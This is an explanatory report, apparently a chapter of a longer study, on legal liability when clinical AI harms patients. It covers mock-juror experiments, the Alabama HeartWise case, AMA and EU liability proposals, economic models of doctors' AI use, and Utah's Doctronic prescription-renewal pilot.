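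More deference to AI would often be good for patients, since a doctor who follows a more accurate system makes fewer mistakes on average. It would hurt patients when the AI is wrong and the doctor has good evidence against it. Catching those errors is the main practical reason to keep a doctor involved, but a doctor who fears being the only one who got it wrong has less reason to speak up.

### From mock jurors to real claims

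Real juries side with patients far less often than these participants did. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* analysed 6,779 American claims. Juries found for the defendant in 92.6% of the 515 that went to trial. The American Medical Association (2026) reports a similar 89% for claims against physicians that closed between 2016 and 2018. In the bleed experiment without AI, only 43.7% of mock jurors sided with the radiologist.

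Part of the gap exists because doctors and insurers have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the trials that remain tend to favour the defence. Real jurors also hear witnesses from both sides and deliberate together, while the mock jurors read a short account of a case and answered alone. The percentages in these experiments therefore can't be used to forecast how often radiologists will lose.

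The differences between versions deserve more trust because participants were randomly assigned to them. MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, saw little reason to think that real and mock jurors reason differently, although the size of an effect might vary between them. He cited a review of 20 years of research, which found that more realistic materials and more representative participants rarely changed a study's conclusions. Experiments comparing mock jurors with people who believed they were deciding a real case had given inconsistent results.

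A trial could easily weaken the effect of the AI's flag. In the British audit, the most common cause of false alarms was patients moving during the scan, which caused 21 of the 69. A defence expert could show jurors the blurred image and explain why a sensible radiologist would have ignored the alarm, though the patient's expert would presumably point to the bleed.

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. More are dropped than settled, although researchers often say that most settle. According to the MPL Association's *Meritless Claims Issue Brief* (2025), which presents the view of malpractice insurers, 64% of claims between 1985 and 2023 were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed. Another 26% settled, and juries decided about 7%. Only 1% of all claims ended in a verdict for the patient, so nearly all patients who receive money get it through a settlement.

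Jurors' expected reactions still matter, because both sides bargain based on what a jury would probably do. In the emergency-care claims, patients who won at trial received $816,909 on average. At that average, a claim with a 10% chance of winning would be worth about $82,000 before legal costs. A dismissed AI warning might raise that chance by the same proportion as it raised the share of mock jurors siding with the patient in the bleed case. If so, the chance would be about 13% and the claim would be worth about $106,000. A lawyer might also pursue a claim they would otherwise have dropped.

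Evidence from actual disputes is only beginning to arrive. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. Judges in England decide such cases without a jury, so the outcomes will be better evidence of how professionals judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI than of how the public does.

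## Liability rules for harm involving clinical AI

The mock jurors only had to decide whether the radiologist had been careless. In a real American lawsuit, the patient must first decide whom to sue and then prove more than carelessness. The doctor, the hospital and the company that made the AI are all possible defendants, and courts judge them by different rules.

### What a patient has to prove

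A malpractice claim has four elements. The patient must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor breached it by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury did real damage. A bad result alone isn't enough, because patients sometimes die even when their doctors are competent.

Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduces a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court opinion in which all four elements are easy to see. Joshua Sampson's father died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014. In August 2015 Sampson, then 29, had a series of heart tests at a clinic, and a software-generated report marked an ultrasound of his heart's main pumping chamber as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner gave him, in effect, a clean bill of health. Seventeen days after that conversation, he collapsed and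 died of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart condition. His widow, Alicia, sued the clinic, the two doctors who owned it, and HeartWise, the company behind the software.

The doctors' duty came from accepting Sampson as a patient. His widow alleged that they breached it by, among other things, misreading his EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and not sending him to a cardiologist. The damage was his death, and for causation she argued that a full examination would have found the condition and led to an implanted defibrillator that would have saved him.

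Breach is often the hardest element to settle. Alicia Sampson's two experts disagreed about the EKG. One accepted that a doctor could read it as normal, and the other thought its quality was so poor that he would have repeated it. Causation can also defeat a strong claim. If a doctor carelessly misses a cancer that would have killed the patient just as soon had it been caught, the patient's family may get nothing.

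A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by buying an unsuitable system or failing to train people to use it.

In a product liability claim, the patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. American courts recognise three kinds of defect: a fault in making a particular item, an unsafe design, and a failure to warn about risks. In principle the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but in design and warning cases courts often require proof of something close to carelessness.

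Product liability rules are hard to apply to AI. A system that misses 5% of brain bleeds isn't defective merely because it missed one patient's bleed, since every such system misses some. The patient would probably have to show that a safer design was feasible, which requires expensive experts and access to the developer's records. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. And under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, drug and medical device makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who are then responsible for acting on the warning.

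### Four combinations of advice and response

The table shows who is most likely to face a claim in each of four cases, depending on whether the AI was right and whether the doctor followed it.

| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor rejects the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI was right | Usually nobody | The doctor, and often the hospital |
| AI was wrong | The doctor and often the hospital, and possibly the developer | Usually nobody |

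When the AI is wrong and the doctor follows it, the doctor is liable only if a reasonably competent colleague would have noticed the error. If no colleague could have noticed it, the patient's best claim may be against the developer, but she would have to prove a defect. When the AI is right and the doctor rejects it, the developer has done nothing wrong, so the patient's claim is against only the doctor and the hospital. The doctor can therefore be liable in both of the situations that usually harm patients, while the developer can be liable only when the AI is wrong.

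Nicholson Price, one of the researchers behind the skin-rash experiment, argued with two other law professors in 2019 that the standard of care makes customary treatment the safest legal choice for American doctors, whatever the AI recommends. A doctor who rejected correct but unusual advice would have a good defence, while one who accepted unusual advice that turned out badly would not. The professors worried that doctors would use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, which would waste its ability to improve on customary care.

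The experiments with mock jurors suggest that this defence is weaker in practice than in theory, since people judged doctors more harshly for departing from the AI's advice. Custom will also change, and once most radiologists check scans with AI, a radiologist who doesn't may fall below the standard of care.

### What the licence did in the Alabama case

The clinic, Isaac Health, ran HeartWise's screening programme under licence. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Austin, Texas, where employees entered them into software that compared each result with fixed protocols and marked it normal or abnormal. The software was simpler than modern AI, but many clinical AI products divide the work between company and clinic in a similar way. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the results. One of the clinic's doctors testified that he didn't think HeartWise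 had received the ultrasound images, and that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died.

Under the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reported that HeartWise wasn't held liable because of this arrangement. That is only partly right. The licence mattered a great deal to the negligence claim against HeartWise, but the court had other reasons for rejecting it:

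- Alicia Sampson had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, and had no evidence of either.
- She argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but she had never included this in her complaint.
- Her cardiology expert blamed the clinic, because the programme was built for people in their fifties and not for a man of 29.
- The errors she described were errors of medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute covers, and she conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

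The court did let a fraud claim against HeartWise continue, because the company's advertising had promised a great deal and there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on its website. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, which the lower court had dismissed even though the doctors had not asked it to. The case returned to the lower court with claims remaining against both the software company and the doctors.

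The licence therefore didn't make HeartWise immune from liability. The judges agreed that a mistake in one of its reports could foreseeably injure a patient, and treated correct data entry and accurate protocols as the company's responsibility. But the contract made the clinic responsible for interpretation, diagnosis and referral, so only the clinic and its doctors could be negligent in those tasks. Joshua Sampson was not a party to that contract and probably never saw it.

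HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray machine, which produces a picture for a doctor to interpret. The comparison becomes less convincing as AI does more of the interpretation. Sampson's report had the word "normal" on it, a conclusion that a doctor would have to draw from an X-ray.

Developers can also protect themselves with an indemnification clause, in which the hospital promises to cover any damages the developer owes. If a patient won $1 million from the developer, she would still receive her money, but the hospital would bear the cost. The developer would have less reason to prevent future errors.

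### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments, and years of automation had left them little practice at it. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on these. Elish argued that the design of the automation had helped cause them.

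A hospital could easily put a radiologist in a similar position. Suppose it uses AI to read scans overnight under a contract that requires a radiologist to confirm every result, and assigns one radiologist 300 scans in a ten-hour shift, which gives her two minutes for each. If she misses an error, the contract, her signature and the AI's log are all evidence that she was responsible, although the hospital set the workload and the developer built the system.

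The doctors in the Alabama case fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. They could have decided that the screening was unsuitable for Sampson, had someone interpret the ultrasound, or referred him to a cardiologist because of his father's death. A doctor is in a moral crumple zone only when she lacks the information, time or authority to prevent the harm, the same things that separate meaningful from ceremonial oversight. Malpractice law partly allows for this, because its standard is what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances. It protects her less if a jury assumes that whoever signed the report was in charge.

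### What American doctors, hospitals and device makers want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, has said for years that it wants to move some of this responsibility away from doctors. Its board approved AI principles that covered liability in November 2023, and Medical Economics quotes the association's commitment to ensuring that physicians' liability for using AI "is limited".

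The proposals of autumn 2026 are more specific. In October the AMA announced a framework that assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, which it said would protect patients and support responsible innovation. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's central complaint that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of the system's development and deployment. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) describes the framework's general principle as being that accountability should rest with whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent or reduce the harm.

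In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to put this into effect. Bettelheim lists the main requests:

- protection from liability for physicians when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- responsibility for hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors when they require the use of a specific AI product and it causes harmful errors
- a duty on AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data

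The case for protecting doctors from liability is strongest when they cannot see the error. The AMA describes an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete lab results, where the physician may have no way to check what data it used. Legal and medical experts also point to triage software, which might wrongly rank a patient as less urgent without the attending doctor knowing. Blaming the doctor in such cases would do little to prevent similar errors, because the doctor could not have acted differently.

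If the law protected doctors who use AI "as intended", the protection would depend on how that phrase was defined. If the instructions for an AI product require a physician to verify every output, then a doctor who fails to catch an error hasn't used it as intended, and the law would protect almost nobody. Developers would have a strong incentive to write such instructions. If "as intended" only means using the product for the right kind of patient, a doctor could approve a dose ten times too high without reading it and still be protected. A better rule would make liability depend on whether a doctor could have noticed the error with the time and information actually available.

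The AMA also wants doctors to stay in charge of AI. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a related AMA policy that AI tools should work at the direction of the treating physician. In November, the AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguished AI, as a supporting tool, from the practice of medicine. Doctors would keep authority over AI while bearing less liability when it fails. The two positions are compatible if the protection covers only errors that doctors can't detect. Broader protection would let doctors make decisions about patients without being accountable for them.

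Hospitals also want developers to take on more responsibility. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said that healthcare providers are the liable party in most states when an AI tool harms a patient. Tanner reported that he described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals generally favour requiring developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, because a hospital can't easily find flaws in a system whose workings it can't inspect.

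AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has concentrated on regulation. It wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The less performance data companies collect after a product goes on sale, the harder it will be for a patient who sues to prove that the product was defective.

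Injured patients need at least one defendant they can realistically sue. The American lawyers who represent them have long opposed limits on doctors' liability, though both lawyers and doctors have a financial interest in the matter. The AMA's proposals could help patients by giving them an insured developer to claim from, but insurance pays only once somebody is found liable. In the Alabama case, for example, Alicia Sampson's negligence claim against the developer failed. If a new law had also protected the doctors, only her fraud claim would have remained. But the clinic might not have qualified for protection, because her expert thought it had used the programme on the wrong kind of patient.

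Some of the change may come without legislation. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Anderson sees another sign of change in the malpractice insurance obtained by Doctronic, a company testing AI prescription renewals in Utah.

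### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to claim against the manufacturer. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. AI that a hospital already uses will generally stay under the old rules unless the manufacturer substantially changes it.

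An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

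Two other provisions affect the doctor's position. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. It also cannot reduce that person's compensation because someone else, such as a doctor who overlooked the error, contributed to the harm.

Under these rules, HeartWise could not have used its licence to limit its liability to Alicia Sampson for a defective product, and she could have sought its records. She might still have lost, because her own experts testified that the programme was a screening tool not meant to diagnose a condition like her husband's. She would have needed to argue that the company's advertising entitled patients to expect more from the programme.

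The directive does not cover a doctor's careless treatment, which each country's own law governs. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue on the basis of fault, including those who sue a hospital or another user of AI. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, the proposal would have let the court presume, in some circumstances, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

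BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, had considered even the 2022 proposal too weak, because people would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault without being able to examine the AI system. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but gives an injured patient no right to compensation.

European patients will soon be able to get compensation for harm caused by a defective AI system without showing that anyone was careless. The company then bears a consequence, and patients may get some explanation through the disclosure rules. But if no reasonable design would have avoided the AI's error and the doctor acted competently, the patient may still have no claim against anyone under these rules.

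### How liability changes the use of AI

Liability affects patients who never sue, because doctors and developers change their behavior to avoid it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a firm that designs an AI and a doctor who decides, patient by patient, whether to consult it. In the model, doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate and too much when it is high.

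The model covers liability under a 2024 federal rule that bars healthcare providers who receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. It leaves out malpractice. In the model, the AI may be less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, and a doctor who follows its wrong advice for one of those patients faces a penalty. The penalty represents the expected cost of enforcement and lawsuits. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* criticised the federal rule for creating new liability for physicians.

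The doctor in the model cares about her patients' health and her own income, and she earns a fee each time she uses the AI. Using it has a cost for the patient, such as a copayment, so the AI is worth consulting only when the doctor is unsure which treatment is right. She benefits financially from using it if the fee is larger than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the AI's error rate.

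Suppose the fee is $20 and the AI is wrong for 15% of disadvantaged patients. If the penalty is $100 per error, the expected cost is $15. The doctor gains an average of $5 each time she uses the AI, so she uses it slightly more than is best for her patients. If the penalty is $300, the expected cost is $45, so she avoids the AI even when it would help some of the patients the rule was meant to protect.

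The developer earns money from each use, so it loses revenue when doctors avoid its product. As the penalty rises further, the developer invests more in accuracy for the disadvantaged group and eventually makes the AI equally accurate for everyone. In the model, the penalty then no longer applies, so the doctor faces no legal risk, keeps her full $20 fee, and again has a reason to use the AI too often.

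Luan and colleagues show that a law requiring AI to be equally accurate for two groups can harm both, because the developer may comply largely by reducing accuracy for the group it used to serve well.

A model like this can show that an incentive exists, but not how strong it is. It assumes that doctors know exactly how accurate the AI is for each group, which few do. It also leaves out doctors who consult the AI and then overrule it, because in the model a doctor who expected to ignore the advice would have no reason to ask. And doctors in the model face a penalty only for following bad advice, whereas mock jurors also penalised them for rejecting good advice. Real doctors face both risks, and which one influences them more probably varies by specialty.

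*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models the quality of the doctor's review more directly. An online platform decides what share of the loss from each error its doctors must bear. A doctor can confirm the AI's diagnosis in five minutes, with 90% accuracy, or make her own in ten minutes, with 95% accuracy. In the paper's example, an error costs 2,000, so the extra five percentage points save an average of 100 per case. The extra effort costs the doctor 60, so she will make her own diagnosis only if she bears more than 60% of the loss.

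The platform's costs are lowest when doctors bear 40% of the liability, so it leaves them to quickly confirm the AI's suggestions. A company can therefore advertise that a doctor reviews every case, and make that doctor partly liable, without giving her a good reason to review it carefully.

Xiao's numbers are illustrative, but the formula implies that liability would stop producing careful review if AI became accurate enough. If the accuracy of quick confirmation rose from 90% to 92%, an independent diagnosis would save only 60 per case, the same as the value of the effort it requires. Even a doctor who bore the entire loss would then gain nothing by doing one, and in this model careful review would no longer be worth much. The doctor would be paying for the AI's errors as an insurer would, but she could also lose her reputation.

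### Whether law follows the demand for a responsible human

Liability law may both reflect and help create the public's wish for a responsible human. Malpractice law developed around licensed professionals long before AI existed. It gives developers a reason to leave final decisions to doctors, as HeartWise did, and gives hospitals that are already liable a reason to keep a doctor's signature on the record. Patients then see a doctor approve everything and come to expect it. When most people in the Romanian dentistry survey named the clinician as responsible for an AI-assisted misdiagnosis, some of them may only have been describing how they thought the law worked.

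New legislation is ambiguous evidence of what the public wants, because it can also serve a profession's interests, as the Illinois therapy law does. The AMA's proposals show that organised doctors want a physician to make the decision and others to carry more of the liability. Surveys suggest that patients would object to this shift in liability if it meant that doctors no longer had to answer for their own mistakes.

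Since 1992, injured Danish patients have been able to claim from a public compensation scheme without suing a doctor or proving negligence. In the 2021 Danish survey on medical AI, respondents still gave more weight to the doctor's final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment than to any other feature, including whether the AI was explainable. This is partial evidence against the idea that people want a responsible doctor mainly because the law requires them to blame one.

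The survey did not ask the same questions in a country with American-style malpractice law, and some respondents may have understood "responsibility" as control over the decision. Danish doctors still face complaints and professional discipline. Even so, the result is hard to explain if people want accountability only so that they can sue somebody. European lawmakers can make it easier to get compensation from a software company, but many patients will probably still want a doctor to answer to them.

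## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In the Alabama case, doctors made the final decisions about Joshua Sampson's care, so his widow could sue them. Utah is testing a system in which AI would eventually renew most patients' prescriptions without a doctor making the decision. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions for residents with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership* (2026), described the pilot as the first state-approved program in the country that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

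To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. She then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit the AI's guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must pass complicated cases to a physician, and the patient can ask for one at any point.

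The list began with 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and the state has since removed one. It includes vitamin D, the antidepressant sertraline, and apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal, which the company says covers checking the patient's identity and retrieving medical records.

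### What the state set aside

Ordinarily, only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can waive such rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in the title. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the first renewals took place in December, a few weeks before the announcement.

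Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not pursue the company for unlicensed practice when the AI renews a drug on the list. The division also won't discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber on these renewals if she did nothing else and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The agreement also waives the company's state duty to keep each telehealth patient's medical record and make it available to the patient. Patients keep their existing legal remedies. The office and the division approved the trial, but the company must cover any claims against them that arise from its work.

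The waiver for named prescribers is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because it protects the human rather than the system. A clinician's name can appear on a renewal she has never seen, and her licence is safe because she had so little to do with it. A patient who sees her name may reasonably assume that she made the decision.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

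| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

Other accounts describe the phases differently. Medical Economics reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The list has at least nine broad classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 advance reviews, while the agreement requires them for only 250 patients. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so practice may now differ from the signed agreement.

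Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the law behind the waivers, said in the January announcement that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". That is a fair description of phase one, but in phase three no physician would review 90–95% of renewals unless the AI, a pharmacist or the patient referred the case to one.

### Five months of results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every renewal. The table applies the reported percentages to 1,000 requests.

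| Outcome | Reported rate | Per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| First physician approved | 91% of those | about 655 |
| First or second physician approved | 97% of those | about 698 |
| AI escalated the case instead | 28% | 280 |
| Physician found the escalation overly cautious | 31% of those | about 87 |

The 97% figure overstates how often physicians agreed with the AI. A second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first had asked for more information instead of approving it, so the second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If a second physician had also checked the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, the same rate as the first, another 59 would have been in dispute, and both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. The 91% figure is a better estimate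 of how often one physician agreed with a renewal. If escalations are included, the first physician agreed with the AI in about 848 of 1,000 cases.

Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But second opinions on only the disputed renewals can't establish that, because nobody knows how many of the approved renewals a second physician would have questioned.

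When the pilot began, EMARKETER relayed an even higher figure, a claim that the AI matched doctors' renewal decisions 99% of the time. The figure probably comes from the company's earlier study of 500 urgent-care video and phone visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Those visits were not for renewals, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of them.

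The two kinds of error also have different consequences, since an unnecessary escalation takes some of the patient's time, while a renewal she shouldn't have had may harm her. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would help some of the 87, but it would probably also increase the number of renewals that neither physician would approve, which was about 22 per 1,000 requests.

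A more basic problem is that the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys had begun to fail and neither the AI nor the physician had seen the test result, they could agree and both be wrong. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that a patient's full health record matters most in managing chronic disease, the pilot's purpose. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, without requiring either.

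The office reasoned that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that both require blood tests for safe use. The same memo proposed requiring laboratory results for apixaban and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The office argued more convincingly that many clinicians in ordinary care also renew prescriptions without a complete record.

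After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### What the later figures add

On October 22, the public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If the AI had recommended 72% of all requests, the total would be about 1,670, so the five-month percentages probably cover only requests that reached a decision. They would then exclude, for example, people who gave up partway or wanted a drug that wasn't on the list. The pilot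 is meant to help patients who are running out of medicine, and for that purpose the low completion rate may matter as much as the agreement rate.

In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If they reviewed about 600, that is roughly 2%, close to the 3% that neither physician approved in the first five months. A safety concern doesn't mean a patient was harmed, and in phase one a physician can stop the renewal. In phase three, the agreement allows physicians to check only 5–10% of renewals. At that rate, they could have expected to see about one of the 13, and the patient would already have had the prescription. Sampling can reveal that an AI's error rate is rising, but it can't protect most of the patients affected.

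Sampling also works only if someone outside the company can check the results. KUER reported that ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, were reviewing the company's figures for the state. In another presentation, the State of Utah listed the lack of standard reporting for near misses and adverse events among its regulatory gaps.

### The medical board's objection

Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the state's medical board to learn from experience and write suitable policies, but the board found out about the pilot after it had begun. On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, calling for the program's immediate suspension. The signers argued that every refill requires a clinician to consider doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without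 this review may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the program already met the standard of care because a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. The department reminded the board that its role was advisory, objected that members had written the letter outside a public meeting, and invited them to review the pilot's data. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that the department also attributed the board's concerns to "misperceptions" and said state law had not required it to consult the board.

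The state defended phase one in its reply, but the board was mainly worried about the later phases. A good record while physicians check every renewal shows how well the AI and the physicians perform together. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* quoted the company's promise of "continued physician involvement throughout". For most patients in phase three, that would mean a small chance that a physician looked at their renewal later.

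The two sides also disagreed about whether doctors had been involved enough in approving the pilot. The state said that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and that their suggestions had led to many changes. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

The board's description of a refill is an ideal. According to the May memo, covering clinicians in ordinary practice often work through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests, although good national data are lacking. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. Doctronic is therefore partly replacing oversight that was a formality long before AI. The memo also cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Many of them would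 otherwise get their renewals late or not at all.

Some of the criticism was specific enough to act on, although doctors have a professional interest in keeping control of prescribing. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before the AI could renew apixaban. The later slides list one drug, presumably flecainide, as removed and an outside evaluation as started.

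Relations between the medical board and the AI office improved over the summer. On June 18, they had a long discussion about forming a working group (Utah Medical Board, 2026). Board member William Hamilton stressed liability and accountability, while James Sutton, another member, complained that the discussion had started from "how do we do this" and not "should we do this". Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, later told Fierce Healthcare that they had set up a joint working group.

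By then the state was asking the board to help it assess about 40 further proposals. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October on new pilots that included acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) named Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic, and reported that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. In one of the new pilots, an AI can issue a patient's first acne prescription, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Utah is keeping doctors' review when AI starts a treatment but plans to end most review of renewals.

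### Who answers when no clinician decided

Suppose a woman takes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. A blood test at her clinic has just shown that her dose is too high, but the clinic's message never reached her. She truthfully tells the AI that she has had the test. The AI cannot see the result, so it renews the same dose for 90 days. She develops an irregular heartbeat and has a stroke.

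Had a doctor signed the renewal, she would know whom to blame first. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (2026), summarised by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues describe the usual line of responsibility as short: a named clinician with a licence, a board that can discipline her, and an insurer. With an automated renewal, they count five parties:

- the company that developed the AI
- a physician working for it under contract, who checked other patients' renewals earlier in the pilot
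- the state agency that approved the pilot
- the pharmacy that filled the prescription
- the patient herself, who accepted the company's terms

Each of them would have a defense in this woman's case. The developer could point to the missing test result, and the physician never saw her request. The agency had encouraged record sharing but not required it, the pharmacist had filled a valid renewal, and the woman had agreed to the terms.

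The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so blaming them would be unfair. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is rightly responsible for some of the harm they do.

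Doctronic fits this description only in part. Nobody at the company could have predicted this woman's stroke, but they could easily predict that an AI without access to laboratory results would sometimes renew the wrong dose. The company could have required the results or left the drug off its list. People can be responsible for a risk they knowingly create, even if they can't foresee each victim. The difficulty in Utah is that several parties each control part of the decision, so a patient may have trouble holding any one of them responsible for all of it.

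Parsons and Rodman would probably object even if the company accepted full responsibility. They argue, as quoted in UVA Research News, that a clinician truly owns a decision only when she "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". A physician who checks a renewal in phase one can meet both conditions. In phase two, the patient may already be taking the drug by the time she reasons about it. The named prescriber on an unreviewed renewal in phase three meets neither condition, because she hasn't considered the case and the waiver protects her licence.

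A lot of ordinary practice also falls short of this standard. A clinician who clears a queue of refills between appointments has a stake in the outcomes but hardly reasons about them. Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician who expects to see the patient again considers which choices will preserve the relationship if things go badly, and a patient without a regular doctor doesn't get that consideration either.

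Routine renewals are the hardest case for their argument because most continue a treatment that a clinician and patient have already chosen, with few new risks to weigh. Their argument is stronger when something has changed, as it had for the woman with the thyroid condition. The AI is supposed to escalate such cases, but it can do so only if the change appears in the information it receives.

### Whether insurance can replace an answerable clinician

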